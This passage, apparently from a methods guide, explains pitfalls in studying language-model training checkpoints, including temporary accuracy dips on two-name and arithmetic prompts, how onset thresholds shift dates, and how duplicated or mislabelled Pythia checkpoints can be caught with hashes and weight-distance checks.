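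The successes came with sharp changes in attention. Heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on a few useful positions, such as the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance, so the rest of the network was nearly ready. But the imposed patterns also supply the positions to attend to, which are a large part of the answer in a copying task, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. They report that their findings also hold with more than one prompt.

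One run's failure at step 2,000 is weak evidence about what models of that size have learned by then. The experimenter should test several seeds and report how many pass.

### Scores that fall and recover

A failure at one checkpoint may also be temporary. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Accuracy in choosing between the two names started near 50%, fell, and later rose almost to 100%. Pythia-160M fell as low as 31.7%, and all nine further runs they tested fell below chance. To check that they hadn't just picked an unlucky checkpoint, they located the minimum with one set of names and tested it with another. The minimum was at the same checkpoint for both sets.

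During the dip, certain attention heads were copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the correct name's margin in all four models tested, and changing the name those heads read changed which name they promoted. At this stage, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gave that name less than 1% of its attention. A score well below 50% is therefore evidence that the model uses some information from the prompt, but in a way that leads to the wrong answer.

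Much later in training, scores can collapse and recover within a few checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests in which a shallow pattern competes with the real task. One prompt gives three subtraction or addition problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern answers 4 instead of 8. OLMo 3 32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Someone who tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

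Wen and colleagues rule out several simple explanations for the swings. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks rose smoothly. The swings also appeared in the models' probabilities, so a threshold in the metric didn't create them. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. A single extra training step hardly changed the results, but this is weaker evidence because many steps separate two public checkpoints and small changes could add up.

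They suggest that shallow and general solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. None of their tests involves grammar, but a sentence with an attractor has a similar design because a shallow rule (agree with the nearest noun) competes with the correct one. An experimenter should therefore check neighbouring checkpoints before reporting that an ability is missing.

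### Dating an onset

Public checkpoints can narrow the onset of an ability only to an interval. If Pythia fails a test at step 512 and passes at step 1,000, the change happened somewhere between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues use the midpoint of the interval, here step 756, which could be off by up to 244 steps. They find the interval by binary search, which needs about eight tests instead of 154 but assumes that a model never loses an ability once it has it. They report that this assumption held for their tasks. In a case like OLMo 3's, the search could find where the model regained an ability instead of where it first succeeded.

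The uncertainty grows when a study compares two onsets. Suppose a probe fails at step 256 and passes at step 512, while the model's own scores fail at step 512 and pass at step 1,000. The delay could be anything from almost nothing to almost 744 steps.

Other collections have wider gaps between checkpoints. He et al. note that OLMo 3 has no checkpoint from its main training stage between steps 0 and 1,000, and that SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart, or about 94 billion tokens. If a property is already present at the first trained checkpoint, researchers can tell only that it appeared by that point in training.

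Retraining a model with more frequent checkpoints gives finer dates, but for a different run. The official Pythia-160M had its lowest accuracy on the two-name prompts at step 2,000. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true minimum could lie anywhere between them. *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a retrained copy with checkpoints every 50 steps in this period, whose accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. The copy's loss stayed within 0.056 of the official model's from step 2,000 onwards but differed by 0.287 at step 1,000, so dates from early in its training may not apply to the official model.

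The threshold for "onset" can move the date even further. Suppose accuracy rises by the same amount every time the step number doubles, from 50% at step 64 to 100% at step 4,096:

| Rule for onset | Step |
|---|---|
| Above the chance range on 1,000 items (53%) | 83 |
| At least 25 of 36 items correct (69%) | 323 |
| 75% accuracy | 512 |
| 90% accuracy | 1,783 |

All four dates describe the same curve. A larger test set alone moves the onset from step 323 to step 83. If a study used the first rule for a probe and the last for the model's own scores, it would report a delay of 1,700 steps even if the two curves were identical. The experimenter should choose one rule for both before seeing the results, and publish the full curves along with the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed.

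### Checkpoints with the wrong weights

Checkpoint experiments assume that a file labelled "step 512" contains the weights from step 512, which was not always true for Pythia-2.8B. Xun found duplicated weights before running the main experiments and switched to a sound version of the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found duplicates and left that model size out.

William Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the problem through five generations of uploads. In the most recent standard version, two of the file formats contained the same weights at every step, nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. In a third format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step. Li says EleutherAI is fixing the files.

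With the first fault, "step 1" is a fully trained model, so every probe succeeds from the start and the ability seems to have no onset. Researchers would notice the error only if they read samples of the model's text, which would be fluent. With the second fault, the learning curves look normal but belong to another model, so a comparison of the standard and deduplicated versions would find no difference.

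Xun's check uses a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short string that is practically never the same for different data. The experimenter hashes the weights of every checkpoint and confirms that no two steps match. File sizes and successful loading can't reveal the fault, because a duplicate is the same size as the correct checkpoint and loads just as well. Comparing steps within one model would miss Li's second fault, since those copies differ from step to step, so the experimenter also has to compare hashes across models.

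Hashes can't catch every mislabelled run. *PolyPythias* includes 160-million-parameter runs meant to differ from the original Pythia-160M only in their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the step-0 weights of the three released runs differ from the original's by a relative distance of about √2, as expected for unrelated random matrices of the same size. But the step-1 weights it compared match the original's exactly, which suggests that a reset replaced the new starting weights. If so, the published step-0 weights are the wrong untrained baseline for those runs, and any similarity between the runs is poor evidence that starting weights don't matter.

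A second inexpensive check would catch this. The experimenter measures how far the weights move between successive checkpoints,

‖W_next − W‖ / ‖W‖

One training step should barely change the weights. If the relative distance between the weights at steps 0 and 1 (the norm of their difference divided by the norm at step 0) is near 1.4, the two files don't belong to the same run. If it is exactly zero, one file is a copy of the other. Measuring the loss at step 0 also helps. It should be close to 10.8 nats per token for a vocabulary of 50,000, and a much lower loss means that the "untrained" model has already been trained.
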